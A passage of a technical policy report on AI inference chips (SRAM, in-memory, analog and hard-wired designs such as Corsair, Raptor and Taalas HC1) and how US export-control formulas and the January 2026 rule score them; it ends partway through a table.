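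Hadidi's model supports the general case for more bandwidth. With the layout of the decode hardware held fixed, doubling the memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 39 to 49 per cent, while doubling the arithmetic speed cut it by at most 1.8 per cent.

### Arithmetic among the memory cells

d-Matrix's Corsair also stores weights in SRAM, but it spreads the arithmetic circuits through the memory. The diagrams in Srivastava, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *MLIR Graph Compiler for In-Memory Inference Computing*, show layers of multiply-and-add circuits alternating with layers of memory. The weights stay where they are, and the chip sends each token's intermediate results past them. The neighbouring circuits multiply these numbers by the weights and add up the products. Engineers call this digital in-memory computing. The numbers remain ordinary bits throughout, so the arithmetic is as exact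 as on any other processor at the same precision. Sheth told ITmedia that d-Matrix first considered an analog version before choosing the digital one.

A Corsair card has 2 gigabytes of SRAM that supplies 150 terabytes per second, according to d-Matrix (2025). It also has 256 gigabytes of LPDDR5, a low-power type of DRAM, which supplies only 400 gigabytes per second. The card draws up to 600 watts and plugs into a standard PCIe slot. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Corsair In-Memory Computing For AI Inference at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) describes eight of the cards in an ordinary Supermicro server. Sheth says the card runs with air cooling.

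Eight Corsair cards have 16 gigabytes of SRAM in total, which is enough for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. *Going Vertical* (d-Matrix, 2026) gives this model as an example of what one server can run. A full rack of Corsair cards has 128 gigabytes, the same as an LPX rack.

A Corsair server can hold a much bigger model in its slower memory. Its eight cards have about 2 terabytes of LPDDR5 with a combined bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, two-thirds that of a single H200. The illustrative mixture-of-experts model described earlier would fit. Generating each token requires reading 35 gigabytes of weights at 8 bits, so the server could generate at most about 91 tokens per second for one user if the cards shared the reading evenly. That speed is usable, but the in-memory circuits contribute little to it because the weights must first be read from ordinary DRAM.

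d-Matrix instead suggests using the SRAM for a draft model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens and a large model checks them together, much as it reads a prompt. The large model then needs fewer passes through its weights. Corsair can also take over other steps from GPUs. Satyam Srivastava of d-Matrix said that pairing a Corsair server with older Nvidia GPUs could raise their utilisation from about 20 per cent to as much as 80 per cent. If that held in ordinary use, an operator could get far more text out of GPUs it already owned. *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026) reports the company's claim from an interview, without test results. Corsair is now shipping and entered full production in 2026.

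Axelera, a European company that began with low-power chips for small devices, also uses digital in-memory computing. Stevens (2026) reports in *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware* that its Europa chip has been shipping since September 2026. Axelera has also announced Titania, a 400-watt design for servers that draw 6 kilowatts. Manuel Botija, Axelera's head of product, says such a server could perform like one with leading data-centre GPUs, but the hardware is not yet on sale. Burke, in *Axelera Titania Brings Native FP8 and FP4 to In-Memory Compute*, gives a target of 2027 and says the main memory will be LPDDR6, so Titania will also depend on external DRAM for large models.

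Fractile, a British start-up that wants to bring memory and computation closer together, is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 it raised $220 million, partly to manufacture its first processors. Hadidi's catalogue of 39 accelerators lists Fractile's chip as speculative, with projected specifications.

### DRAM under the processor

Raptor, d-Matrix's planned successor to Corsair, uses DRAM to gain capacity while avoiding the long sideways path for data. Its processor chip, made on one of TSMC's 4-nanometre processes, sits face to face on a DRAM chip, with connections 36 micrometres apart. The connections cover the whole surface instead of just the edges, so there can be enough of them to provide very high total bandwidth even if each runs relatively slowly. A Raptor card has 32 gigabytes of this memory and a planned bandwidth of 100 terabytes per second, compared with 22 terabytes per second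 for a Rubin GPU.

Heat is the main difficulty. The charge in a DRAM cell leaks away, faster at high temperatures, so the chip has to keep refreshing the data by rewriting it. Standard DRAM keeps its data for 32 milliseconds at 85°C but for 4 milliseconds at 105°C, the temperature d-Matrix designed for, so Raptor has to refresh eight times as often. d-Matrix divided the DRAM into small banks with fewer rows to refresh, and calculates that refreshing will take up 1.37 per cent of the bandwidth. It also put the processor on top, where a liquid-cooled plate can touch it.

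Throwing away a bonded pair of chips is expensive, so the company also had to plan for faulty memory. Each DRAM chip has 840 banks, including 72 spares that can replace faulty ones anywhere on the chip. An error-correcting code repairs remaining errors in the data.

Stacking more layers of DRAM would add capacity but make the heat harder to remove. HotHardware reports that Raptor uses up to four layers, but Tom's Hardware and ServeTheHome both describe a single layer. Sudeep Bhoja, d-Matrix's chief technology officer, told the Hot Chips audience that getting one layer to work had been hard enough. Raptor stores about half as much data per square millimetre as HBM4. Bhoja attributed most of that gap to the less advanced type of DRAM his company uses, and d-Matrix has not named its manufacturer.

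The evidence is strongest for the energy saving. d-Matrix received a test chip called Pavehawk in August 2025 and reports that it used about 0.4 picojoules per bit in the worst conditions tested. At Hot Chips a year later, Bhoja gave a figure of 0.37 picojoules and said it had been measured. Both figures come from working chips, but d-Matrix measured them in its own laboratory.

The resulting 296 watts correspond to the bandwidth of a whole card. Hadidi lists a Raptor card as having two chips and an estimated power of 844 watts, exactly twice the budget of 422 watts per package. If each card has two packages, moving the data would take about 35 per cent of its power. Tom's Hardware compares the 296 watts with the budget for a single package, which would put the share at about 70 per cent and leave little power for arithmetic.

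The speed figures are projections. d-Matrix expects a rack of 72 cards to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, at 988 tokens per second per user with a context of a million tokens. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 of the rack's 2.3 terabytes of memory, and the company calculates that the rest could hold the caches of about 54 such users. Reading all 2.3 terabytes once at the rack's combined bandwidth would take 0.32 milliseconds, which would allow about 3,100 tokens per second for each user. The projected speed is about a third of that, so bandwidth does not rule it out. Whether 72 cards can exchange data quickly enough is untested. Aayush Ankit, who led the design of Raptor's system architecture, has said that "communication becomes a bottleneck soon enough," although he was criticising SRAM chips.

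d-Matrix and the University of British Columbia also presented a paper on the design at ISCA 2026, a computer architecture conference. According to Tom's Hardware, the paper projects about 4.7 times the throughput per card of HBM-based designs. The comparison relies on simulations that use measurements from early silicon, and the paper concedes that performance suffers once a model and its caches outgrow a single rack. No third party has measured Raptor's speed. Knight's report from November 2026 still gives 2027 as its release date.

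Other groups are working on the same idea. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes from researchers at Peking University and two Chinese chip companies, Xi'an UniIC and Houmo AI. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) simulates a chip with 80 gigabytes of DRAM in four layers, a bandwidth of 16 terabytes per second and a processor made on an older 7-nanometre process. Samsung showed a concept at Hot Chips for stacking HBM on top of the processor, but it has no production date. Stacked DRAM is therefore likely to outlast any one start-up's product, though nobody has yet shown it serving a large model to real users.

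### How conspicuous the machines would be

The amount of equipment an operator needs depends on how much fast memory each device has. The table below shows the minimum hardware needed to hold a trillion weights at 8 bits. It leaves out the KV cache, host processors, networking and cooling. The power figures for Rubin, Groq and Raptor use Hadidi's estimates, and those for Corsair use d-Matrix's rating.

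| Where the weights are stored | Devices needed | Combined bandwidth | Approximate power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPUs, HBM4 | 4 GPUs | 88 TB/s | 7 kW | Liquid |
| Groq 3 LPUs, SRAM | 2,000 chips | 300,000 TB/s | 750 kW | Liquid |
| Corsair, SRAM | 500 cards | 75,000 TB/s | 300 kW | Air |
| Corsair, slower DRAM | 4 cards | 1.6 TB/s | 2.4 kW | Air |
| Raptor, stacked DRAM (planned) | 32 cards | 3,200 TB/s | 27 kW | Liquid |

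An operator who wants to run a very large model from SRAM needs far more space and power than one who uses GPUs. Hadidi's estimates imply that a single LPX rack draws about 96 kilowatts, and it usually sits beside a GPU rack that draws even more. Such an installation belongs in a purpose-built data centre. Anyone who can detect large GPU clusters from their power use or cooling equipment should be able to detect it in the same way.

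Raptor would let large models run in less space. Hadidi estimates that the full 72-card rack would draw about 61 kilowatts, two to three times the 20 to 30 kilowatts that Botija gives for an ordinary company's air-cooled rack. For a smaller model, three cards drawing about 2.5 kilowatts could hold the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits. Their combined bandwidth would allow more than 4,000 tokens per second for one user, compared with 69 on an H200, though delays between the cards would reduce that speed. d-Matrix is designing Raptor mainly for whole racks, but if it also sells cards in small numbers, a buyer could run a mid-sized model at high speed in a server room with liquid cooling.

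Corsair and Titania servers would be the hardest to notice. Eight Corsair cards draw up to 4.8 kilowatts, and a Titania server is meant to draw 6. Botija describes customers installing one in a rack they already have, next to their storage and networking equipment. The building's power supply and cooling would not have to change, so an inspector would need purchase records, access to the machine or data from its software to learn that it was running AI models.

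## Analog memory arrays and models built into silicon

The in-memory chips from d-Matrix and Axelera still use digital multiplier circuits. Analog in-memory computing doesn't need them because each memory device multiplies an input by the weight it stores. A hard-wired chip keeps digital arithmetic but fixes one model's weights in the circuit at the factory. Neither design has to fetch weights from a separate memory to generate a token. Most of the evidence on analog language models comes from simulation, while a hard-wired chip has run a small model in a public demonstration since February 2026.

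### Multiplying with electric current

An analog array is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. The chip stores a weight by setting a device's conductance, which measures how easily current flows through the device. To multiply an input by that weight, the chip applies a voltage that represents the input. By Ohm's law, the current through the device equals the voltage times the conductance, so it represents the product. The devices in a column all feed the same wire, where their currents add up.

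An example layer has two inputs, 1 and 2, and four weights. A conductance of 10 microsiemens (µS) represents one unit of weight and 0.1 volts represents one unit of input, so 1 microampere (µA) represents one unit of output.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: input 1, or 0.1 volts | Weight 2 (20 µS) gives 2 µA | Weight 3 (30 µS) gives 3 µA |
| Row 2: input 2, or 0.2 volts | Weight 1 (10 µS) gives 2 µA | Weight 4 (40 µS) gives 8 µA |
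| Total on the column wire | 4 µA | 11 µA |

The correct outputs are 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures each column's current and turns it into a number. The array computes all four products and both sums at once. An array with 512 rows and 512 columns would do about 262,000 multiplications in one step.

A conductance cannot be negative, so designers store a weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices, or measure it from a fixed offset that the chip subtracts (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026, *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*). They divide a large matrix into tiles, one per array, and digital logic adds up the partial results.

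Several kinds of memory can store the conductances. Resistive memory (ReRAM) typically forms or dissolves a conducting path in a thin layer of oxide. Phase-change memory (PCM) switches a material between a glassy and a crystalline state, and flash memory traps charge that alters how well a transistor conducts. All three keep their state without power, so a chip can hold the weights in place for as long as it runs the model. Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that project analog arrays would be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100 GPU for models small enough to fit on the arrays.

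### Converter and device errors

A 4-bit ADC that measures from 0 to 15 µA in steps of 1 µA would read both columns in the example correctly. A 2-bit ADC covering the same range can only report 0, 5, 10 or 15 µA, so it would read the columns as 5 and 10 µA. Keeping 4 bits and halving the range would give finer steps for the first column but cut the second column's reading from 11 to 7.5 µA. Precise ADCs need a lot of chip area and energy, so most designs use coarse ones and often apply a single range to the whole array.

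The memory devices add errors of their own. The chip may set a conductance slightly too high or too low, each reading contains random noise, and the conductance drifts over time. If every conductance in the example fell by a tenth, the currents would be 3.6 and 9.9 µA, and the 4-bit ADC would return 4 and 10.

In a deep model, these errors pass from layer to layer. Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, as it would run on ReRAM arrays with 6-bit ADCs one day after the arrays were programmed. Its average benchmark accuracy fell from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent.

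They recovered most of the loss without retraining the model or changing the arrays. Their method first subtracts the average input, and a digital circuit can add that average's contribution back to the output from a stored value. It then mixes the weights so that no column carries an unusually large current. For example, if two columns would have carried 12 and 0, a suitable mixture puts about 8.5 on each. The ADCs can then use a narrower range with finer steps, and digital logic undoes the mixing after the reading. With both changes, Phi-4 scored 72.2 per cent. The result is still a simulation, but it covers a larger model than most earlier work. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes previous analog studies of language models as limited to 1 to 3 billion weights.

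The older remedy is to train the model with simulated analog errors so that it learns to tolerate them. *Analog Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper by Julian Büchel and colleagues, did this with Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B. Despite the noise, both performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. According to Karfakis and Gupta, the training took billions of tokens. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) trained only a small set of added weights, which reduced the work, and recovered part of a large accuracy loss in Llama 3.1 8B.

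A few groups have tested fabricated chips on other tasks. In 2025, researchers at Peking University reported a resistive-memory chip, made with a commercial production process, that solved matrix equations almost as accurately as digital hardware. Solving equations differs from running a language model, so the result is stronger evidence that the devices work than that analog inference would work at scale.

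### The work that stays digital

An analog array is best at multiplying by weights that never change. But attention also multiplies the new token's data by the keys and values in the KV cache, which grows with every token. Karfakis and Gupta use digital circuits for these multiplications and for the model's first and last layers.

The operations that remain digital limit the total energy saving. Suppose multiplications by fixed weights use 90 per cent of a chip's energy, and analog arrays make them a hundred times more efficient. The chip would still use about 11 per cent as much energy as before, a ninefold reduction. An IBM talk, *Tile efficiency is not system efficiency*, identifies the auxiliary operations that limit the efficiency of a complete system.

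*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) proposes computing attention in analog form too. ReRAM and similar memories are unsuitable because writing to them is too slow, uses too much energy and wears them out too soon. The design instead uses gain cells, which store charge on a capacitor as DRAM does but have a separate transistor for reading, so reading does not drain the charge. One array holds the keys and another the values for the last 1,024 tokens, and each new token overwrites the oldest. To avoid power-intensive ADCs, a circuit turns the accumulated charge into a pulse, and a digital counter measures the pulse's length.

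The team simulated the circuits for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process and adapted GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, to work within the circuits' limits. The chance scores in the table are what random guessing would achieve.

| Test | Chance | Original GPT-2 | GPT-2 with simulated analog attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | About 25% | 22.7% | 22.8% |
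| WinoGrande (resolving references) | 50% | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 25% | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a word) | Near 0% | 32.6% | 27.9% |

Leroux and colleagues found no apparent limitation in these results, but GPT-2 was close to chance on the first two tests, so its accuracy could not fall much. The analog version lost nearly 5 points on LAMBADA, which is a more informative test. It is not yet known whether a much larger model would stay accurate with keys and values stored at only eight levels.

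One attention head uses 6.1 nanojoules per token. The design used up to 90,000 times less energy than an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, and was 300 times faster. This comparison covers only attention, and the GPU had just twelve small heads to process, which probably left most of the chip idle. Analog multiplications account for only about 30 per cent of the design's energy use, and digital control and routing account for about two-thirds.

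Space is another constraint. Each head would occupy 0.5 square millimetres, assuming an emerging type of transistor that packs more densely than silicon transistors. If the area scales in proportion, one 8,000-token conversation with the 70-billion-weight model described earlier would need about 5,000 square millimetres, or six chips of the largest ordinary size. Stacking the arrays could reduce the footprint.

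Mixture-of-experts models seem well suited to analog memory, because non-volatile devices need no power to hold the weights of idle experts. *Efficient scaling of large language models with mixture of experts*, from IBM, examines how such models would run on memory devices stacked in three dimensions.

Capacity is still a problem, since a trillion weights would fill about 3.8 million 512-by-512 arrays, or twice as many with two devices per weight. The IBM talk also describes keeping every expert permanently in place as an unsolved problem. Chowdhury and colleagues propose running the experts most sensitive to noise on digital hardware and the rest on analog arrays. The analog hardware could then be less precise, but the digital experts would need conventional memory.

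### Why training is harder than inference

Inference writes each weight once and then reads it for every token, whereas training keeps changing the weights. A training run on 15 trillion tokens that updates the weights every 10 million tokens would update them 1.5 million times. On an analog array, each update would take time and energy, introduce new programming errors and wear down the devices.

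The updates are also very small, and a device with 16 distinguishable levels cannot record a change of a hundredth of a level. The chip can add up small changes in digital memory until they amount to a full level, but for a whole model that means storing and moving a second large set of numbers, and analog computing was supposed to remove that data movement.

Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, use this kind of accumulation to train only low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are pairs of thin matrices whose product the system adds to a weight matrix. The original weights stay fixed on the arrays. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers, 0.8 per cent as many as the matrix. Their method improved fine-tuning under noisy conditions for models with up to 8 billion weights.

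None of these experiments involved pretraining a large model on analog arrays. A developer using analog chips to cut inference costs would still need a digital cluster to train the model, and the operations on that cluster would count towards a training threshold as they do now.

### Counting analog operations

A digital processor needs four multiplications and two additions for the two-by-two example, which count as eight operations under the usual convention of two per weight. The analog array has no separate steps to count between applying the voltages and reading the currents.

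Analog computation is usually measured by counting the operations a digital chip would have needed for the same result. For training, a rule of thumb puts this total at six operations per weight per token, whatever the hardware. It is less clear whether the total would count under the statutes. Read literally, they would cover only the digital part of the work, because a current flowing through a resistor is neither a floating-point nor an integer operation. A regulator could argue that the laws are meant to cover equivalent computation, but an explicit definition would be safer. Nobody yet trains large models on analog hardware, so legislators have time to write one.

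Counting compute from the hardware is harder. The formula that Sastry and colleagues rely on uses each chip's peak rate, and engineers could disagree about that rate for an analog chip, depending on whether they include empty cells in the arrays or the digital work that corrects analog errors. Estimates based on electricity use would be further off. If the projected efficiency gain over the A100 proved correct, an estimate that assumed A100 efficiency would be 40 to 140 times too low.

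Calculating TPP, the US export metric, also requires a bit length, and an analog chip may have several. The gain-cell design takes 4-bit inputs, stores 3-bit keys and values, and produces 5-bit outputs. Using the output precision instead of the stored precision would raise its TPP by two-thirds. Because of noise, a converter sold as 8-bit may also deliver fewer useful bits. Karfakis and Gupta use effective bits, the resolution left after the converter's noise and distortion. This measure is more meaningful but requires testing the finished chip.

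A meter on the chip could avoid part of the problem. Digital logic has to start every array reading, so a meter could count the readings and multiply by the number of cells in the array. This would give a reproducible upper limit on equivalent operations, if regulators first agreed on the convention.

### A chip that runs one model

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, uses a different method to keep weights in place. Its first chip, the HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. The chip stores the weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are fixed during manufacturing by the pattern of its metal wiring. A smaller amount of SRAM holds the KV cache and any adapters.

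Taalas's HC1 chip computes digitally, so it lacks the noise and drift of an analog array. Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, claims that a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and multiply by it. He has not disclosed how, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). TSMC makes the HC1 on a 6-nanometre process, which is several years old. At 815 square millimetres, the chip is close to the largest that ordinary equipment can print.

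In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports that the HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user. An H200 running the same model at 8 bits is limited to about 600 tokens per second because it must read 8 gigabytes from memory for each token. The HC1 avoids this limit because its weights are built into the chip. At two operations per weight, the HC1's speed corresponds to about 2.7 × 10^14 operations per second, only 14 per cent of the H200's peak.

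The speed figure comes from Taalas's own laboratory. Taalas credits Artificial Analysis for the Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras results in its comparison chart, but not for the HC1's. Willison (2026) tried the public demonstration and reported in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that it was so fast that a video would have looked like a screenshot. His account confirms that the chip is very fast, but not the exact speed.

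Part of the HC1's speed comes from compressing its weights into a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit formats, which lowers quality. Bajic acknowledges that its answers are worse than those from a GPU. A contractor who worked on the project also writes, in The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, that the compression "clearly impacts model quality". Neither gives a benchmark score for the loss. The model was also modest to begin with. A compressed version runs, though very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

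A server with ten HC1 cards draws 2.5 kilowatts and needs no liquid cooling. If every card sustained the advertised speed, the server would produce 170,000 tokens per second, enough for about 1,700 short messages of 100 tokens each. The Weekly Kaitchup puts the cost at about $0.0075 per million tokens.

Larger models would need many chips. Taalas expects its next generation of chips to hold 20 billion weights each, so a trillion-weight model would take 50. If each card still drew 250 watts, all 50 would draw about 12.5 kilowatts. Every chip would hold a different part of the model, so the factory would have to make 50 variants. The company's figure of 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, comes from a simulation.

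Bajic planned to deploy a frontier model on the new chips in winter 2026, but AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026). AMD (2026) had announced the deal in August, saying it would combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs. A Russian news report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), puts the price at up to $2.9 billion, including $1.4 billion in conditional payments, and adds that AMD has not said which products will use the technology or when.

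### What an owner can change

The HC1's owner can adjust the context length and load LoRA adapters, which alter the model's behaviour without changing the wired weights. Replacing the model requires a new chip. Taalas says it has to change only two metal layers to make one and can deliver working cards two months after receiving the weights. The HC1 appeared about 19 months after the model it runs, but the company also had to design the underlying chip in that time.

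Whether customers will accept a fixed model depends on how long it stays useful. The Next Platform argues that major releases are becoming less frequent and that people grow attached to particular models. It also reports the company's estimate that training a model costs 100 times as much as customising a chip for it. *AI baked into silicon*, an essay on the governance of such chips, argues instead that new frontier models appear about every six months, so a company competing at the frontier is better off with flexible hardware. On that schedule, a two-month production time would take up a third of the model's time at the frontier. Frequent releases matter less for a household appliance or a translation device, which may need the same modest abilities for years.

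### Copies that nobody can recall

A hard-wired chip gives its owner a permanent copy of a model. *AI baked into silicon* points out that the maker cannot log its use, withdraw access or correct a dangerous flaw, and that the same is true of an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. But unlike a file, each additional chip has to be made in a factory.

The essay also warns that an attacker could use the adapter memory to remove a model's safeguards, though it says this would probably be harder than fine-tuning an open-weight model. That may be too optimistic, because Taalas offers adapters as a feature, and an owner with full access to them would not need to bypass any security. A manufacturer could make the chip accept only adapters it had digitally signed, but the chip would then lose some of its advertised flexibility.

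Hard-wired chips have an advantage over ordinary GPUs for export policy, because the buyer cannot use them to train a new model or run a different one, such as a model built for military purposes. A country that bought a million of them could still run a public service on them without depending on a foreign cloud.

Training thresholds do not apply to these chips, because wiring a finished model into silicon involves no training. If Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, training it took about 7 × 10^23 operations, a fourteenth of the EU threshold.

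Oversight is more promising at the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip. The designer must give it the layout of every metal layer, including those that encode the weights, and the foundry knows how many wafers it processes. A standard wafer yields about 60 chips of the HC1's size before testing, so an order for 300,000 chips would take at least 5,000 wafers. A government could require the designer to identify the model and submit safety tests before production begins. *AI baked into silicon* calls for thorough testing at this stage because a flaw found later would remain in every chip sold.

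Such a rule would depend on the designer's honesty unless someone could check the layout. A foundry that received an unfamiliar pattern of metal could not easily tell which model it represented. For an open-weight model, an inspector who knew the encoding could compare the pattern with the published weights. A developer with secret weights would have to entrust them to the foundry, and a well-equipped laboratory might be able to recover them from the finished chip. The check would also work only where the foundry's government cooperated, and a design that does not need the newest manufacturing process could be made at more foundries.

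## How export rules score a chip, and which new designs they miss

A US exporter first calculates a score from the chip's peak arithmetic rate, whether the chip is a GPU, an LPU or a model fixed in silicon, and that score determines whether the sale needs a licence. Officials consider memory bandwidth only later, when they decide how strictly to review an application to sell to China, and they count only bandwidth to DRAM. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU reads its SRAM at 150 terabytes per second, but this bandwidth doesn't affect its classification.

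### The two formulas

The main controls on AI chips are in ECCN 3A090, an entry on the US Commerce Control List. (ECCN stands for Export Control Classification Number.) The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) restated the whole entry, including its two formulas:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

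performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Data sheets count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the rate on the data sheet by the bit length. The H200 does 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 15,832. The exporter must use the rate without sparsity. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest TPP counts.

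Counting performance density stops buyers from replacing one controlled chip with several small ones that each score below the limit. Data-centre chips need a licence for some destinations if they meet any of these four tests.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
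| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92 would measure about 811 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that ordinary equipment can print. The a.2 test therefore catches smaller chips that can do as much arithmetic per square millimetre as a full-sized chip at the main limit.

A chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centres falls outside all four tests if its TPP is below 4,800. No test in the table refers to memory.

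### How the formulas treat the new designs

The types of chip the entry covers include GPUs, neural processors, application-specific chips and "in-memory processors". The last category includes digital in-memory chips such as d-Matrix's Corsair, and hard-wired chips such as the Taalas HC1 are clearly application-specific.

It is less clear whether the rules cover analog chips. The tests apply to chips with "one or more digital processing units", and a grid of resistive memory may not count as one. But practical analog designs also contain digital circuits, for attention and error correction. Once a chip has one digital unit, the formula adds up the TPP of all its processing units, and that part of the text does not repeat the word "digital". An exporter who left the analog arrays out of the total would be taking a considerable legal risk.

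The entry also defines a chip's bit length as the largest among the inputs to the multiplication. The gain-cell attention design by Leroux and colleagues would therefore count as a 4-bit chip, even though its outputs have 5 bits.

The HC1's score depends on the precision of the data that its wired weights multiply, which is unknown. Generating 17,000 tokens per second takes about 272 trillion operations per second. With 8-bit inputs, that rate would give a TPP of 2,176 and a density of 2.7, which meets none of the four tests. With 16-bit inputs, the TPP would be 4,352 and the density 5.3, enough to meet paragraph b.1. The true score is probably higher in both cases, because the formula uses the chip's peak rate, and serving a single user leaves most of its layers idle at any given moment.

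Moving memory off the logic die can bring a chip under the rules because of how they define die area. The definition includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface and are used in processes of about 16 nanometres and below. It excludes HBM stacks and DRAM chips bonded under a processor, but SRAM counts because it shares the processor's die. For example, an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,399 and much of its area filled with SRAM has a density of 3.0, so it needs no licence. If the designer moves that memory into DRAM underneath and shrinks the logic die to 500 square millimetres, the density rises to 4.8 and the chip falls under paragraph b.2, although its TPP is unchanged.

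Chips made entirely with older, planar transistors have no applicable die area, so the formula would require dividing by zero. This probably means that only the 4,800 test can apply to them. That could matter for analog memory, which designers often make with older processes. Leroux and colleagues, for example, simulated their circuits at 28 nanometres.

### The H20

The original controls of October 2022 combined an arithmetic limit with a limit on the speed of a chip's links to other chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. A year later, the Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those criteria with the present paragraphs a and b. Nvidia's H20 then showed how much inference performance a chip could keep while staying below the new limits.

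Nvidia then cut arithmetic speed in the H20, which does 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold in paragraph b.1. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 limit in paragraph b.2. Its TPP is 15 per cent of the H100's.

But Nvidia kept the memory fast. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. With the dense 70-billion-weight model described earlier, an H20 could generate at most 57 tokens per second for one user, compared with 48 on the H100. It was much slower at processing prompts, needing at least 0.95 seconds for 2,000 tokens, compared with 0.14 on the H100. The H20 was a poor substitute for training models, but it was in some respects the better chip for a company that wanted to run them for a modest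 number of users at a time, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

The US government closed this gap in April 2025 without changing either formula. Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it to obtain licences for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. That summer, the government agreed to license H20 sales, but Chinese officials then blocked purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*.

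In its April decision, the US government acknowledged that memory bandwidth matters for export policy, but the decision was a notice to one company. 3A090 still has no bandwidth test for processors, so a chip designer that has not received such a notice can classify its product from TPP and performance density alone.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put this policy into effect and added a bandwidth limit for processors to the rules.

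Under the rule, officials review an export application case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter provides a set of certifications. Otherwise, they review it under a presumption of denial.

These two numbers determine only how the government reviews a licence application. Some commentary wrongly describes them as the line below which a chip is free of export controls. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 still needs a licence for China, as it did before, and a case-by-case review can still end in refusal. An exporter who shipped H200s to China without a licence because they scored under 21,000 would be breaking the law.

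To qualify for the easier review, the exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders, that the buyer has adequate security, and that no military user will receive the chips or use them remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Asia must first be sent there before going to China. Applications to ship chips to China directly from another country still face a presumption of denial.

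Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which data moves between a chip and its DRAM chips, whether inside or outside its package. The definition gives HBM and the graphics memory GDDR as examples but does not mention SRAM. The exporter must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of any DRAM in its package and its peak power use, but need not report the capacity or speed of the chip's SRAM.

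The definition refers to separate DRAM chips, but engineers can also build DRAM-like cells on the processor die, as in the gain-cell design. On a literal reading, bandwidth from those cells would not count either.

### Five chips scored

The table applies the published formulas to five chips, using peak rates without sparsity at 8 bits.

| Chip | TPP | Main memory bandwidth | Total DRAM bandwidth as defined | Licence needed for China? | Position under the January 2026 limits |
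|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s, HBM | 4,000 GB/s | Yes, because of the April 2025 notice | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s, HBM | 4,800 GB/s | Yes | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6.0 TB/s, HBM | 6,000 GB/s | Yes | Just below both |
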